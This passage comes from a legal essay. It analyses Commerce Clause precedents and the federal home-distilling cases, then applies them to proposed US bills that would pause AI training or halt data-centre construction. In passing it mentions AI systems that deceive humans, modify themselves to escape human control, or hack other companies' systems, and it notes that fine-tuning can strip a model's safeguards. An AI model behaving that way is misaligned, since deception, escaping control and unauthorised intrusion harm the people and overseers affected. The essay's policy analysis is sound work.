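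O'Connor also attacked the dictionary definition, which is wide enough to cover windowsill gardening. She would have required evidence that enough people belonged to the women's class to affect the national market, and she thought the government had produced none. If courts always defer as the majority did, she wrote, "little may be left to the notion of enumerated powers".

Thomas wrote separately that growing and using marijuana at home is not commerce in the original sense of the word. In reply to Scalia, he argued that Congress did not need to ban medical growing to control the drug trade, because California's rules set medical growers apart from drug dealers. He also argued that the ban was not proper, because it displaced the state's ordinary authority over health. If Congress could regulate Monson's plants, he wrote, it could "regulate virtually anything", including potluck suppers.

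### The ban on home stills

The present campaign against *Raich* grew out of a much older federal ban on home distilling. Americans may make beer and wine at home, but federal law forbids them to make spirits in a house or in any shed, yard or enclosure connected with one. The maximum penalty is a $10,000 fine and five years in prison. Congress first barred stills from houses in 1866 and re-enacted the ban two years later in an act on liquor taxes.

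During the Civil War, Congress raised the tax on spirits from 20 cents a gallon in 1862 to $2 in 1865 (National Law Review, 2026). A House committee estimated in 1867 that at least seven-eighths of all spirits escaped the tax. The 1868 act cut the rate to 50 cents and tightened enforcement. Lawyers still disagree about why the act kept the ban on home stills. The federal government's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026) cites an 1866 Treasury report of "great numbers of small stills" hidden in city garrets and cellars, and testimony to the House committee about one in the cellar of a house. An Ohio brewer's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (Alt, Grossman and Shapiro, 2026) replies that the committee's report mainly described fraud by large commercial distillers, who found it cheaper to bribe officials than to pay the tax. It adds that two tax inspectors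 told the committee they had never found an illegal still in a house.

Both sides have some evidence, since the record suggests that home stills existed but were a small part of the problem. The House testimony came too late to explain the original ban of 1866, although Congress had that testimony when it passed the ban again.

The Hobby Distillers Association and four of its more than 1,300 members sued in Texas over the ban on home distilling in December 2023. One of the four, Scott McNutt, had received a warning letter in 2014 because federal officials thought he might have bought a still. John Ream, who owns a brewery in Newark, Ohio, filed a similar suit a month later. He had picked out a five-gallon still for about $600 and wanted to make whiskey for himself and his wife. He said he would pay the tax. In both cases, the government at first defended the ban under the taxing power and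 the commerce clause.

### The Texas ruling on commerce

Judge Mark Pittman ruled for McNutt and the association on 10 July 2024, in an opinion that Sauer and colleagues reproduce with their petition. He first rejected the tax argument. On commerce, he assumed without deciding that home distilling as a whole affects the interstate market. He then read *Wickard* and *Raich* as allowing Congress to regulate local, noncommercial conduct only if the rule also serves a comprehensive statute that regulates commerce and is necessary to make that statute effective.

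The main federal statute on the liquor market, the Federal Alcohol Administration Act, requires permits and regulates labels, bottling and unfair competition. Pittman held that it was not comprehensive in the way the wheat and drug acts were. The wheat act controlled supply to raise prices, and the drug act banned every transaction it did not expressly allow. The alcohol act does neither; for example, he wrote, it does not "mandate the quantity of spirits that a distillery may produce". He held in the alternative that the ban was not necessary to the alcohol act, mostly because the ban has no jurisdictional element and resembles the gun law in *Lopez*.

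The alternative holding is weak. The federal ban on growing marijuana had no jurisdictional element either, and the Court upheld it. Pittman also treated home distilling as noncommercial without applying the definition of economics in *Raich*. Whiskey is a commodity and distilling produces it, so the activity is economic under that definition, and a court could add up its effects as the Court did with wheat. His first holding is more persuasive as a reading of what distinguished the wheat and drug statutes. It also favours production caps, because a federal limit on quantity is what he found missing from the alcohol act.

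The government appealed but did not contest the commerce ruling, so the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, treated the argument as forfeited in a footnote to *McNutt v. US Department of Justice* (2026). Somin (2026), in *Fifth Circuit Strikes Down Federal Law Banning Home Alcohol Distilleries*, called the decision an important win for federalism but thought its significance was limited because the court did not decide the commerce question. Pittman's opinion remains the only one in either case to decide that question, and other judges do not have to follow it.

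### Two appeals courts, eleven days apart

On 10 April 2026 the Fifth Circuit affirmed Pittman on the taxing power. Judge Edith Jones wrote that the taxing power alone cannot support the ban, because the ban raises no revenue and even reduces it by stopping people from making spirits that the government could tax. The government's better argument was that the ban is a necessary and proper means of collecting the tax on other spirits. Jones answered that Congress could license home distillers, tax them and punish those who cheat, as it does with commercial ones. She also saw no limit to the government's argument, reasoning that if Congress may ban an activity because people could hide taxable conduct at home, it could make remote work a crime.

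On 21 April the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Ohio, upheld the same ban in *Ream v. U.S. Dep't of the Treasury* (2026). Judge Raymond Kethledge agreed that the taxing power alone could not justify the ban, but thought it almost self-evident that its purpose was to help collect the tax. A still is easier to hide in a house than in a registered distillery, which officers may enter at any hour. Judge Andre Mathis dissented, arguing that Ream had no standing to sue because he had not bought a still or received a warning.

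Kethledge's answer to the revenue argument closely resembles *Wickard*. Home-made whiskey replaces whiskey from distilleries, he reasoned, and distilleries reliably pay the tax. A ban moves drinkers from a product that is often untaxed to one that is nearly always taxed. The disagreement between the two courts comes down to a pair of unknown fractions. Let H be the amount people would distil at home if it were legal, t the tax per gallon, p the share of H on which they would pay the tax, and s the share they would replace with taxed spirits if Congress banned home distilling. If everyone obeys the ban, it changes revenue by

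tH(s − p).

At the general rate of $13.50 per proof gallon, the tax on 1,000 proof gallons of home-distilled spirits would be $13,500. If home distillers would pay tax on a fifth of the spirits, the government would collect $2,700 without a ban. If a ban would lead drinkers to replace half of the spirits with shop-bought ones, the government would collect $6,750, a gain of $4,050. But if home distillers would pay tax on four-fifths, the ban would cost the government $4,050. Jones counted the tax that home distillers would have paid but left out the tax on replacement purchases. Kethledge included those purchases and thought Congress could reasonably conclude that most home distillers would not pay. Neither court had figures for the share that would be taxed without a ban or the share that would be replaced under one.

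Kethledge was also more careful than Stevens about limits. Ream's lawyers argued that the same reasoning would let Congress put a token tax on bread and then ban home baking. Kethledge replied that his conclusion rested on facts peculiar to liquor, including tax evasion dating back to the country's founding and a month of testimony before Congress. His reasoning would not cover the bread law, which has no such record. It also offers little support for restricting a new product with no history of taxation or evasion.

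### The campaign to overrule Raich

Ream asked the Supreme Court to hear his case in July 2026. Alt and colleagues asked the justices whether the ban exceeds all of Congress's powers and whether the Court should overrule *Raich*. As a narrower alternative to overruling it, they asked whether the Court should hold that the commerce power does not cover local, noncommercial conduct and that courts must review Congress's use of that power more strictly. They present home distilling as the ideal test because it involves home production for personal use, as *Raich* did, without the complications of drug policy.

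The docket in the Supreme Court's *John Ream, Petitioner v. Department of the Treasury, et al* (2026) lists briefs from Barnett, from Ohio with 14 other states, and from a number of libertarian and conservative groups. One of those groups, the Cato Institute, argues that the original Constitution gave Congress no authority over purely local production, and it traces the error in *Raich* to *Wickard*. The lawyers' request is narrower. A rule covering local, noncommercial conduct would protect Monson and Ream but not necessarily Filburn, who used his wheat in a business. It would offer even less protection to a company that trains an AI model to earn money from it.

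Alt and colleagues also argue that the Court has quietly narrowed *Raich* since 2005 and abandoned its most extreme reasoning. Seven justices relied on *Raich* in *Taylor*, the 2016 robbery case, which is evidence against this claim. But they did not need *Raich*'s dictionary definition, because robbing a drug dealer interferes with actual sales. The definition is therefore the more vulnerable part of *Raich*.

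The government asked the Court to take McNutt's case instead. Sauer and colleagues told the justices that the government was "no longer advancing a commerce-power theory in either case". They argued that the Court should not review the future of *Raich* because neither lower court in Ream's case had addressed it and the appeals courts were not divided on it. Government lawyers were still invoking *Raich* against Ream in the Sixth Circuit as late as January 2026. By dropping the theory, the government gives up one defence of a rarely enforced liquor law and helps to protect a precedent on which federal drug enforcement depends.

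The Court granted the government's petition on 19 October 2026, according to the docket in *Department of Justice, et al., Petitioner v. Scott McNutt, et al* (2026). The justices will decide whether the ban is a necessary and proper means of carrying out the power to tax. McNutt's brief is due on 13 January 2027. His lawyer, Andrew Grossman, also represents Ream and helped to write the petition against *Raich*, but he has little reason to attack *Raich* here because the government does not rely on it. The government wants the Court to hold Ream's petition until it has decided McNutt's case. By late November the Court had announced no decision on that petition.

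### What a ruling could change

If the government wins on Kethledge's reasoning, the ban stands because of the history of liquor taxes, and *Wickard* and *Raich* remain unchanged. Congress would have clearer authority to restrict how people produce a taxed good, at least where evasion is a documented problem.

A narrow win for McNutt would also leave both precedents intact. The Court could hold only that Congress may not protect a tax by banning the activity it taxes. Home distillers would be free of the federal ban, but many would still face state restrictions. According to the National Law Review, Pennsylvania lets residents make 200 gallons of beer a year without a licence but has no such exception for spirits. Congress could also reenact the ban as part of a broader regulation of the liquor market and defend it under *Raich*.

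The greater risk to *Wickard* is how the justices interpret the word "necessary". In her *Raich* dissent, O'Connor (2005) noted that *Darby*, *Wrightwood Dairy* and *Wickard* all relied on the necessary and proper clause to expand federal power. Scalia's opinion rests entirely on that clause, and Stevens invoked it too. The government argues that a law need only be rationally related to a legitimate end, but the Fifth Circuit declined to read a rational basis test into the clause and required the law to be "plainly adapted" to the tax. If the Supreme Court adopted the stricter reading in general terms, challengers would quote it in the next commerce case, and courts might begin to ask for evidence that controlling home production helps to control the market. A generous reading would strengthen *Raich* in the same indirect way.

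The Supreme Court could overrule *Raich* directly only in Ream's case or a later one like it. The effect on production caps would depend on the Court's reasoning. If it held that noncommercial home production is beyond Congress's reach, the limits on sugar companies, drug manufacturers and refrigerant makers would survive, because these are all businesses. If it adopted Thomas's reading of the original meaning, *Wickard* would fall too, and those limits would need another constitutional basis.

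## Forbidding production and compelling purchase: NFIB v. Sebelius

Filburn, Monson and Ream each wanted to make something that federal law penalised or banned. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 instead required people who were doing nothing to buy something. From 2014, most Americans had to have health insurance or make a "shared responsibility payment" with their income tax. In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), or *NFIB*, five Supreme Court justices concluded that the commerce power did not support this requirement, known as the individual mandate. A different majority of five upheld it as a tax. Under the commerce reasoning, *Wickard* does not support compelling people to buy a product, while the tax ruling gives Congress another way to reduce output, through taxation.

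### The uninsured as a class

Twenty-six states, a small-business lobby and several individuals challenged the mandate, and the government defended it with the aggregation principle. One uninsured person has almost no effect on interstate commerce, but the uninsured together use billions of dollars' worth of health care each year. When they cannot pay, hospitals recover the cost from other patients, whose insurance premiums rise. The act also made insurers accept people who were already ill. Without a mandate, healthy people could wait until they fell ill to buy insurance, leaving insurers with mostly expensive customers.

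Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that a power to regulate commerce assumes there is already something to regulate. His objection did not depend on the size of these effects. The Congressional Research Service's *NFIB v. Sebelius* summarises his point that Congress had never before used the commerce power to make people buy a product they did not want. The mandate, he wrote, "compels individuals to become active in commerce". People leave countless things undone every day, and almost any omission affects some market if enough people share it. If that effect were enough to justify regulation, Congress could order people to buy things to solve nearly any problem. Roberts would not extend *Wickard*, which involved a class of people engaged in the same activity, to a class of people who shared only a failure to act.

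The government replied that nearly everyone needs health care eventually, so the uninsured were already in the market and the mandate only regulated how they paid. Roberts answered that Congress may not dictate what a person does today because of what it predicts he will do later. Justices Scalia, Kennedy, Thomas and Alito also rejected the commerce argument in a joint dissent, reasoning that a power to force people into a market would have no limit.

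### Why Filburn was different

Part of Filburn's effect on the wheat market came from not buying wheat, so his case seems to support the mandate well. WGBH's *The Farmer and the Commerce Clause* (2012) compares him with people who did not buy health insurance. Roberts, however, reasoned that Filburn was actively growing wheat, while people without insurance were not doing anything. The joint dissenters likewise thought that regulating a failure to grow wheat would go beyond *Wickard*.

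Filburn would also have owed nothing if he had planted nothing, whereas a person who did nothing failed to meet the insurance requirement. Scalia and Kennedy, who had both voted in *Raich* to uphold the ban on home-grown marijuana, saw no conflict between that vote and rejecting the commerce argument for the insurance requirement. Of the five justices who rejected that argument, only Thomas suggested abandoning the earlier cases. *Wickard* therefore remained the furthest reach of the commerce power, according to *Bringing in the Sheaves* (2015).

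Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for four justices, would have upheld the mandate under the commerce clause. She thought it enough that Congress could reasonably conclude that people without insurance, taken together, have a substantial effect on interstate commerce. She added that the Court in *Wickard* and *Raich* had let Congress restrict people because of sales that might take place later. She answered the complaint that her view had no limits by arguing that *Lopez* and *Morrison* still barred Congress from regulating noneconomic conduct with only a remote effect on commerce, in areas traditionally left to the states. She thought Roberts's reasoning resembled the discredited decisions of the early twentieth century, and she called it "a stunning step back" in remarks from the bench that Gramlich reports.

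Her point about prediction is a good one, because Jackson did rely on the chance that stored wheat would reach the market. But Filburn had already grown the wheat, so Jackson was predicting the effects of a completed act. She was also right that the line between activity and inactivity depends partly on how conduct is described. Going without insurance, for example, can be described as an economic decision to pay one's own medical bills. Still, the line is easier to apply than the old one between direct and indirect effects, since a court can usually tell whether a person could obey a law by doing nothing.

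### The necessary and proper argument

The government also defended the mandate as a necessary and proper means of making the insurance reforms work. This resembled Scalia's reasoning in *Raich*, where he accepted a ban on home growing because it made the ban on interstate trade effective. Roberts was willing to assume that the mandate was necessary, but he did not think it was proper. Solum (2013), in *How NFIB v. Sebelius Affects the Constitutional Gestalt*, quotes Roberts's explanation that earlier laws upheld under the clause had used authority "derivative of, and in service to, a granted power". The mandate instead let Congress create the activity it would then regulate. The joint dissenters agreed that a law can be improper without intruding on state sovereignty if it violates the principle that federal powers are limited.

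A production cap does not have this defect. A grower who exceeds a quota is subject to the law because of what he grew, and the government can argue, as it did in *Wrightwood Dairy*, that regulating him protects its regulation of the interstate market.

### Whether the commerce reasoning is binding

Lower courts must follow a Supreme Court holding, the reasoning the Court needed to reach its result. Anything else is dictum, which may persuade but does not bind them. Verdict's *Reflections on the Pending Supreme Court Challenge to the Affordable Care Act* (2020) argues that because the mandate survived as a tax, the five justices' views on commerce supported no part of the outcome and left the question open. Watts (2012) also thought those views appeared to be dicta, though undeniably influential.

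Roberts disagreed. He wrote that the statute reads more naturally as a command to buy insurance, and that he would have upheld it as a command if the commerce clause had allowed one. He read the statute as a tax only because the clause did not, so in his view the commerce ruling was necessary. The part of his opinion that Ginsburg and her three colleagues joined even has a sentence, beginning "The Court today holds", that places people who "abstain from the regulated activity" beyond the reach of the commerce clause. *NFIB v. Sebelius Triumph Fig Leaf Federalism*, an article from the Cato Institute, therefore treats the commerce ruling as a 5–4 holding split across two opinions.

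However, the four justices who joined that sentence rejected its reasoning in their own opinion. The four dissenters agreed with the reasoning but did not join Roberts's opinion or, as *Postmortem on NFIB v. Sebelius* observes, even mention it. Solum says that whether the sentence is a holding depends on one's theory of precedent. It looks like dictum if a holding consists of the reasons needed for the result, but five votes count for a great deal if a holding is the best prediction of what the Court will do. He also cites research showing that lower courts hardly ever disregard a higher court's statement on the ground that it is dictum.

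The Fifth Circuit acted much as that research would suggest. In 2017 Congress reduced the payment to zero but left the words of the mandate in place. Two years later the court called *NFIB* "extremely fractured", according to the law firm McDermott Will & Emery's *Fifth Circuit Issues ACA Ruling*, but combined Roberts's opinion with the joint dissent and held the mandate unconstitutional. The Supreme Court dismissed the challenge in 2021 because the challengers lacked standing, so it did not settle the commerce question. Defenders of a production cap can assume that *NFIB*'s commerce reasoning is binding without weakening their case, because it restricts only the power to compel activity.

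### Three orders in a production law

Applying *NFIB* to a production law requires some inference, because the case did not concern one. Suppose Congress passed a statute on a dangerous chemical and authorized a regulator to issue three kinds of order.

A manufacturer obeys an order to stop making a chemical by shutting down its plant, and a company that has never made the chemical obeys by not starting. Like the wheat quota in *Wickard v. Filburn*, the order forbids activity rather than compelling it. An order to suspend an AI training run would also forbid activity.

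**Install a safeguard before continuing.** Like the insurance mandate, this order may force the manufacturer to buy something it does not want, but only if it wants to keep producing. The mine operators in *Hodel* could likewise avoid the expense of restoring land by not mining it. The case is closer if the manufacturer has already stopped producing and the regulator orders it to guard its remaining stock, since it cannot obey by doing nothing. That order would probably still be valid, because Roberts was concerned about people who had not brought themselves under federal regulation by some "preexisting activity", and this company made the stock. The same reasoning would apply to a developer ordered to secure a model it had already trained.

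An order requiring a company to make 1,000 tonnes of a chemical it does not produce resembles the insurance mandate in *NFIB*, because it compels the company to enter a market. If the company already makes 800 tonnes, the government could argue that it is only regulating an active producer. The company could answer that the other 200 tonnes are commerce that Congress is trying to create, and *NFIB* does not settle which of them is right. In wartime the government would do better to rely on its defence powers. An order to hand over chemicals already made is different because the production has taken place. An objection based on *NFIB* would be weak there, and the company's better argument would be that the government must pay for the property it takes.

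### What made the payment a tax

Roberts, Ginsburg, Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan upheld the insurance payment under the separate power to tax. They had to distinguish *Bailey v. Drexel Furniture Co.* (1922), which arose after the Court struck down the child-labour shipping ban in *Hammer*. Congress had responded by taxing companies that employed children, and the Court held that this tax was really a penalty. The majority in *NFIB* compared the two charges:

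| | Child-labour tax | Insurance payment |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | A tenth of a year's net profits, even for a minor breach | For many people, far less than the price of insurance |
| Knowledge | Employer had to know the child was under age | Irrelevant |
| Enforcement | Labor Department officials could inspect the business | Tax agency collected it, without criminal prosecution |

The statute called the payment a penalty, but the majority found that it worked like a tax. People paid it with their tax returns, the amount depended on factors such as income and number of dependants, and it raised revenue. A penalty is a punishment for breaking the law, but someone who paid instead of buying insurance suffered no other legal consequence. The government expected about four million people to make that choice, and the majority doubted that Congress had meant to make them all lawbreakers. The payment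 could be a tax even though Congress wanted it to change people's behaviour, since tobacco taxes do that too.

The dissenters accepted that Congress could have written a tax but denied that it had, because the statute said people "shall" have insurance and charged them for disobeying. Watts describes the disagreement as one between the act's effect and its wording. If Congress imposed a charge on production, it could avoid that dispute by calling the charge a tax and leaving the production lawful. Another uncertainty would remain, because the Court in *Drexel* had also objected that the tax set out a detailed course of conduct for employers. The Congressional Research Service points out that the *NFIB* majority did not address this factor, although it was arguably where the two laws were most alike.

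### A charge on output above a threshold

Congress could let each company make a certain amount free of tax and charge it for every unit above that. If q is the company's output, T the threshold and t the rate, a company above the threshold owes

t(q − T).

Suppose that a chemical sells for $1,000 a tonne and that the threshold is 100 tonnes. Beyond that point, the cost of making another tonne starts at $600 and rises by $4 with each extra tonne. The company keeps expanding until the cost of one more tonne, including the tax, equals the price:

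| Tax per excess tonne | Total output (tonnes) | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 200 | $0 |
| $200 | 150 | $10,000 |
| $300 | 125 | $7,500 |
| $400 | 100 | $0 |

A tax of $300 removes three-quarters of the excess and still raises money. A tax of $400 has the same effect as a quota of 100 tonnes, but it raises nothing and looks like a prohibition, so a court would be more likely to call it a penalty. The majority in *NFIB* declined to say exactly where a charge becomes too punitive, so the safest design would leave some companies producing above the threshold and paying the tax. The tax would also have to apply at the same rate throughout the country, because the Constitution requires excise taxes to be uniform.

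This alternative would be most useful if the Court narrowed or overruled *Wickard*. *Butler*, which struck down a farm tax, would count against it. But in *NFIB* the Court upheld a tax on going without insurance even though five justices thought Congress could not order people to buy it. A genuine tax on output might therefore survive even if the Court would strike down a direct cap. It would also raise a simpler question than the pending case on home stills, because it would not ban anything.

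A tax controls output less reliably than a quota. If the price of the chemical rose to $1,200, the company taxed $300 a tonne would increase its output from 125 tonnes to 175, while a quota would still hold it to 100. That may be tolerable if the harm grows gradually with output, but it is a serious weakness if a single producer could do great harm, because a developer that expected enough profit from a very large training run could pay the tax and lawfully complete it.

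## Bills in Congress to pause or ban advanced AI development

The main bills in Congress to slow AI development rely on prohibitions, not taxes. One would stop developers from training their largest models, and another would stop anyone from building the data centres used to train them. A third, milder bill would have the Energy Department evaluate advanced systems. None of these bills has become law.

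### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause work on other advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules.

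The ban covers systems that exceed human cognitive performance in most domains, and systems capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. Sanders and Casar, the sponsors, first proposed a wider definition. Their one-page summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks. The wording had changed to "exceeds" by the time they introduced the bill, according to their statement in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The change matters because a system could match people at many tasks well before it surpassed them at most tasks.

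The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives three examples: the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. This provision could cover many more systems than the ban on superintelligence, since a system may be able to deceive people without being especially intelligent. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input.

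*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would start at once and end when the department was fully staffed and had set its rules. A president who was slow to staff the department would prolong the pause. Until it ended, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system (fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model), or deploy an unreleased one. Afterwards, under a system resembling nuclear licensing, a company would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment.

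Some company decision-makers, and individuals acting on their own, could go to prison for up to 20 years for reckless violations, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Other offenders could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. Recklessness is easier to prove than the wilful violation that the Atomic Energy Act punishes.

The bill would ban developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligence. Acquiring or distributing a system usually involves a transaction, often across a state line, and Congress could restrict those transactions under *Darby*. The government would have to rely on *Wickard* to stop a developer that planned to keep its model to itself.

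### Where the compute threshold falls

The pause applies to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a figure the head of the new department would adjust each year. Suppose that a data centre has 10,000 chips and that each performs 10^15 operations a second during training. It would reach the threshold in

10^25 ÷ (10^4 × 10^15) = 10^6 seconds,

or about 12 days. Ten thousand chips is a modest number by the standards of the largest data centres, so the threshold would cover more than frontier models. If it stayed at 10^25 while computing became cheaper, it would cover more developers every year.

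Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, set a threshold ten times higher in S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill defines an advanced system as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the bill tracker CongressDocket. The same data centre would need almost four months to perform that many. The bill would create an evaluation programme in the Energy Department rather than impose a general pause. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* explains that the programme would assess, among other things, whether systems can operate autonomously for long periods or modify themselves to escape human control. The department would also have to propose ways to continuously monitor the hardware and cloud computing that developers use.

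Sanders's pause also covers modification and fine-tuning, so its threshold could affect hobbyists. A hobbyist could download a published model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations and fine-tune it at home with 10^20, a 200,000th as many. If the pause works as The Standard describes, he would be modifying a covered system. He would have a better as-applied challenge than any large developer, since he sells nothing and his own effect on commerce is negligible.

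The government could answer, as it did to Monson in *Raich*, that Congress may regulate the whole class. A drafter could avoid the dispute by exempting fine-tuning that uses little compute, much as Congress exempted small wheat farms. But this would be risky, because even a little fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards.

### The data-centre moratorium

Six months earlier Sanders had proposed to limit computing capacity instead. His *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214, 2026) would halt the construction of new AI data centres and the upgrading of existing ones from the day it became law. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez called it "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" in his office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.

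A site counts as an AI data centre if its operators use it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a term the bill does not define. It also counts if its power capacity exceeds 20 megawatts and its equipment either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or uses liquid cooling. This second definition does not mention AI, so it could cover a large weather-forecasting supercomputer.

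The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly ended it. Those laws would have to require federal approval of AI products before release, prevent AI from displacing workers, and ensure that new data centres did not raise consumers' electricity bills. The bill sets no penalty for building during the moratorium, but the Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance.

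Developers could keep training on the computers they already had. At the rate in the example above, a run of 10^27 operations would take a little over three years. A freeze on capacity would therefore delay very large runs without capping their size, and developers could shorten the delay by combining several sites.

S. 4214 would be easier to defend under the Commerce Clause than a limit on training, because building a commercial data centre is plainly economic activity and the builder buys chips and equipment from other states and abroad. Under *Morrison*, Congress's safety purpose would not matter. The bill would also prohibit exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws, which Congress could do under its power over foreign commerce.

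### Findings about interstate commerce

The findings in S. 4214 are mostly quotations from well-known people in technology. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI will "wipe us out" at 10 to 20 per cent, and several company heads support a pause if others join it. None of the findings identifies an effect on interstate commerce.

Some findings do concern the economy. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicts that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, and Amazon reportedly plans to replace at least 600,000 warehouse workers with robots. A government lawyer could cite these as evidence of a national effect. But that effect would occur only after a company builds a data centre, trains a model in it and sells the model to employers, who then dismiss their workers. The majority in *Lopez* rejected an argument that relied on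 a similar chain of events. The finding that one data centre in Louisiana will use three times as much electricity as New Orleans is more useful, because it describes an effect of the building itself.

Sanders and Casar also argue for their superintelligence bill on grounds of danger. Neither their summary nor the announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, mentions interstate commerce. That is weak evidence about the bill's contents, since sponsors seldom put constitutional findings in their publicity. The announcement does describe events that would support a finding about interstate commerce. It says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all acknowledged cases in which their AI systems hacked into other companies' systems.

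Four findings, in plain words, would give a court more to work with:

- **The market:** Developers buy chips, electricity and data across state lines and sell access to their models throughout the country.
- **Competition:** A developer that limits its training loses customers to rivals that do not, so a state that acts alone mainly drives the business elsewhere.
- **Harm in other states:** A single model can damage computers in many states, even while its developer is still testing it.
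- **Models kept in house:** A limit that exempted unreleased models would fail, because a developer can use such a model in its own business, release it later or lose it to a thief.

The market finding would support the argument that training is economic, but it could not settle the point because *Morrison* leaves that question to the courts. The competition finding would explain why Congress, rather than the states, has to act. Justice Day dismissed the same argument in *Hammer*, but *Darby* overruled that decision.

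The third finding would help the most because it does not depend on adding up small effects. Congress reasoned similarly about nuclear accidents in 1954, and *Hodel* supports that reasoning. The finding supports a ban on systems that can carry out cyberattacks better than it supports a pause on all training above 10^25 operations, which would cover many models that have harmed nobody. To justify the pause, Congress would also need to find, with evidence, that nobody can reliably tell in advance which large models will be dangerous.

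The finding on models kept in house uses the reasoning of *Raich*, so it works best in a statute that also regulates the market. The superintelligence bill would regulate the market through its charters and approvals. S. 4214 leaves it to later laws to regulate AI products, so a court might doubt that the moratorium protects a scheme Congress has not yet enacted.

Congress would do well to include such findings when it passes the bill, rather than add them afterwards as it did with the gun law in *Lopez*. House rules also require a bill's sponsor to file a statement naming the constitutional power behind it. The statement carries little weight in court because judges decide whether Congress had the power to pass the law regardless of which power the sponsor named, as the tax ruling in *NFIB* shows.

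### Adding a jurisdictional element

S. 4214 would apply to a data centre without proof of any link to interstate commerce. Leaving out a jurisdictional element would not be fatal, as *Raich* shows. An element would matter more in a limit on training, if a court doubted that training is economic. Congress could choose among several wordings:

| The limit applies if | The government must prove | Weakness |
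|---|---|---|
| The training run uses chips that crossed a state or national border | Where the chips came from | The chips' journey shows little about the effect of the run |
| The developer intends to sell access to the model across state lines | The developer's plans | A developer that intends to keep the model escapes |
| The run affects interstate or foreign commerce | An effect in each case | The developer can dispute the effect of its own run |

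Almost every large training run would meet the first condition. Lower courts have accepted a similar link in gun cases, but Thomas criticised this kind of element in *Hemani*. The second wording is the safest constitutionally, but it would not cover the modern equivalent of Filburn.

The third is the broadest, and *Taylor*, the case on robbing drug dealers, would make it easier to prove. If Congress may regulate the whole market for AI models, the government could argue that any training run above the threshold affects that market. A developer would reply that *Taylor* concerned robberies of people who were already selling something.

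The most practical draft would join all three conditions with "or". The government could rely on whichever it could prove, and a court that rejected one could leave the others in force. Even so, requiring proof of any condition is a drawback in a law meant to stop training immediately, because a developer could contest the link to interstate commerce in court and ask a judge to let the run continue meanwhile.

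A data-centre bill could use a simpler jurisdictional element, such as a requirement that the site draw power from an interstate grid or serve customers in other states. The customer test would be necessary because most of Texas has its own grid. Neither findings nor a jurisdictional element would resolve an objection based on another part of the Constitution, such as its protection of speech.

### Prospects in the next Congress

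All these bills will lapse when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them and could redraft them first. The superintelligence bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), although several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. S. 4214 had no cosponsors when LegisLetter last updated its entry, *S. 4214* (2026), in April.

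Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterms, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Representative Yassamin Ansari, who helped introduce the House bill, wants her party to put the pause and the ban at the top of its agenda "on day 1". There is also some bipartisan interest in regulation. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that ten House members from both parties asked their leaders in September to speed up AI oversight bills.

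President Donald Trump could veto any of these bills, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber. His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before developers release new models, and he told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". Some advocates of regulation are also hesitant. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors of the superintelligence bill but told Roll Call that his group preferred "a more measured approach".

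Local voters have gone further than Congress. Landes cites a count in which voters passed about 33 restrictive measures out of roughly 45 ballot measures on data centres in the midterms, mostly because of concerns about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. States and the communities they authorise can restrict construction under the police power, but a company that one county turns away can build in another.

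## Whether frontier training runs can be aggregated

The Supreme Court has never decided a case about anything like a training run, so a judge would have to reason from cases about wheat, lumber and marijuana. The result could depend on who trains the model and what they do with it. A company that sells access to its model resembles the lumber manufacturer in *Darby*, while one that keeps its model for its own use resembles Filburn. A university that gives a model away, or a hobbyist who adapts one at home, is harder to classify.

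### What a run costs

At the $1.16 a bushel that cooperating farmers received in 1941, Filburn's 239 excess bushels were worth about $277. A training run of 10^25 operations, the threshold in Sanders's proposed pause, costs far more. As an illustration, suppose that a chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a slower rate than in the earlier data-centre example, and rents for $2 an hour. The run would take

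10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds,

which is about 7 million chip-hours, or about $14 million. The same assumptions give these figures for other runs:

| Activity | Chip-hours | Value or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning at home, 10^20 operations | 69 | $139 |
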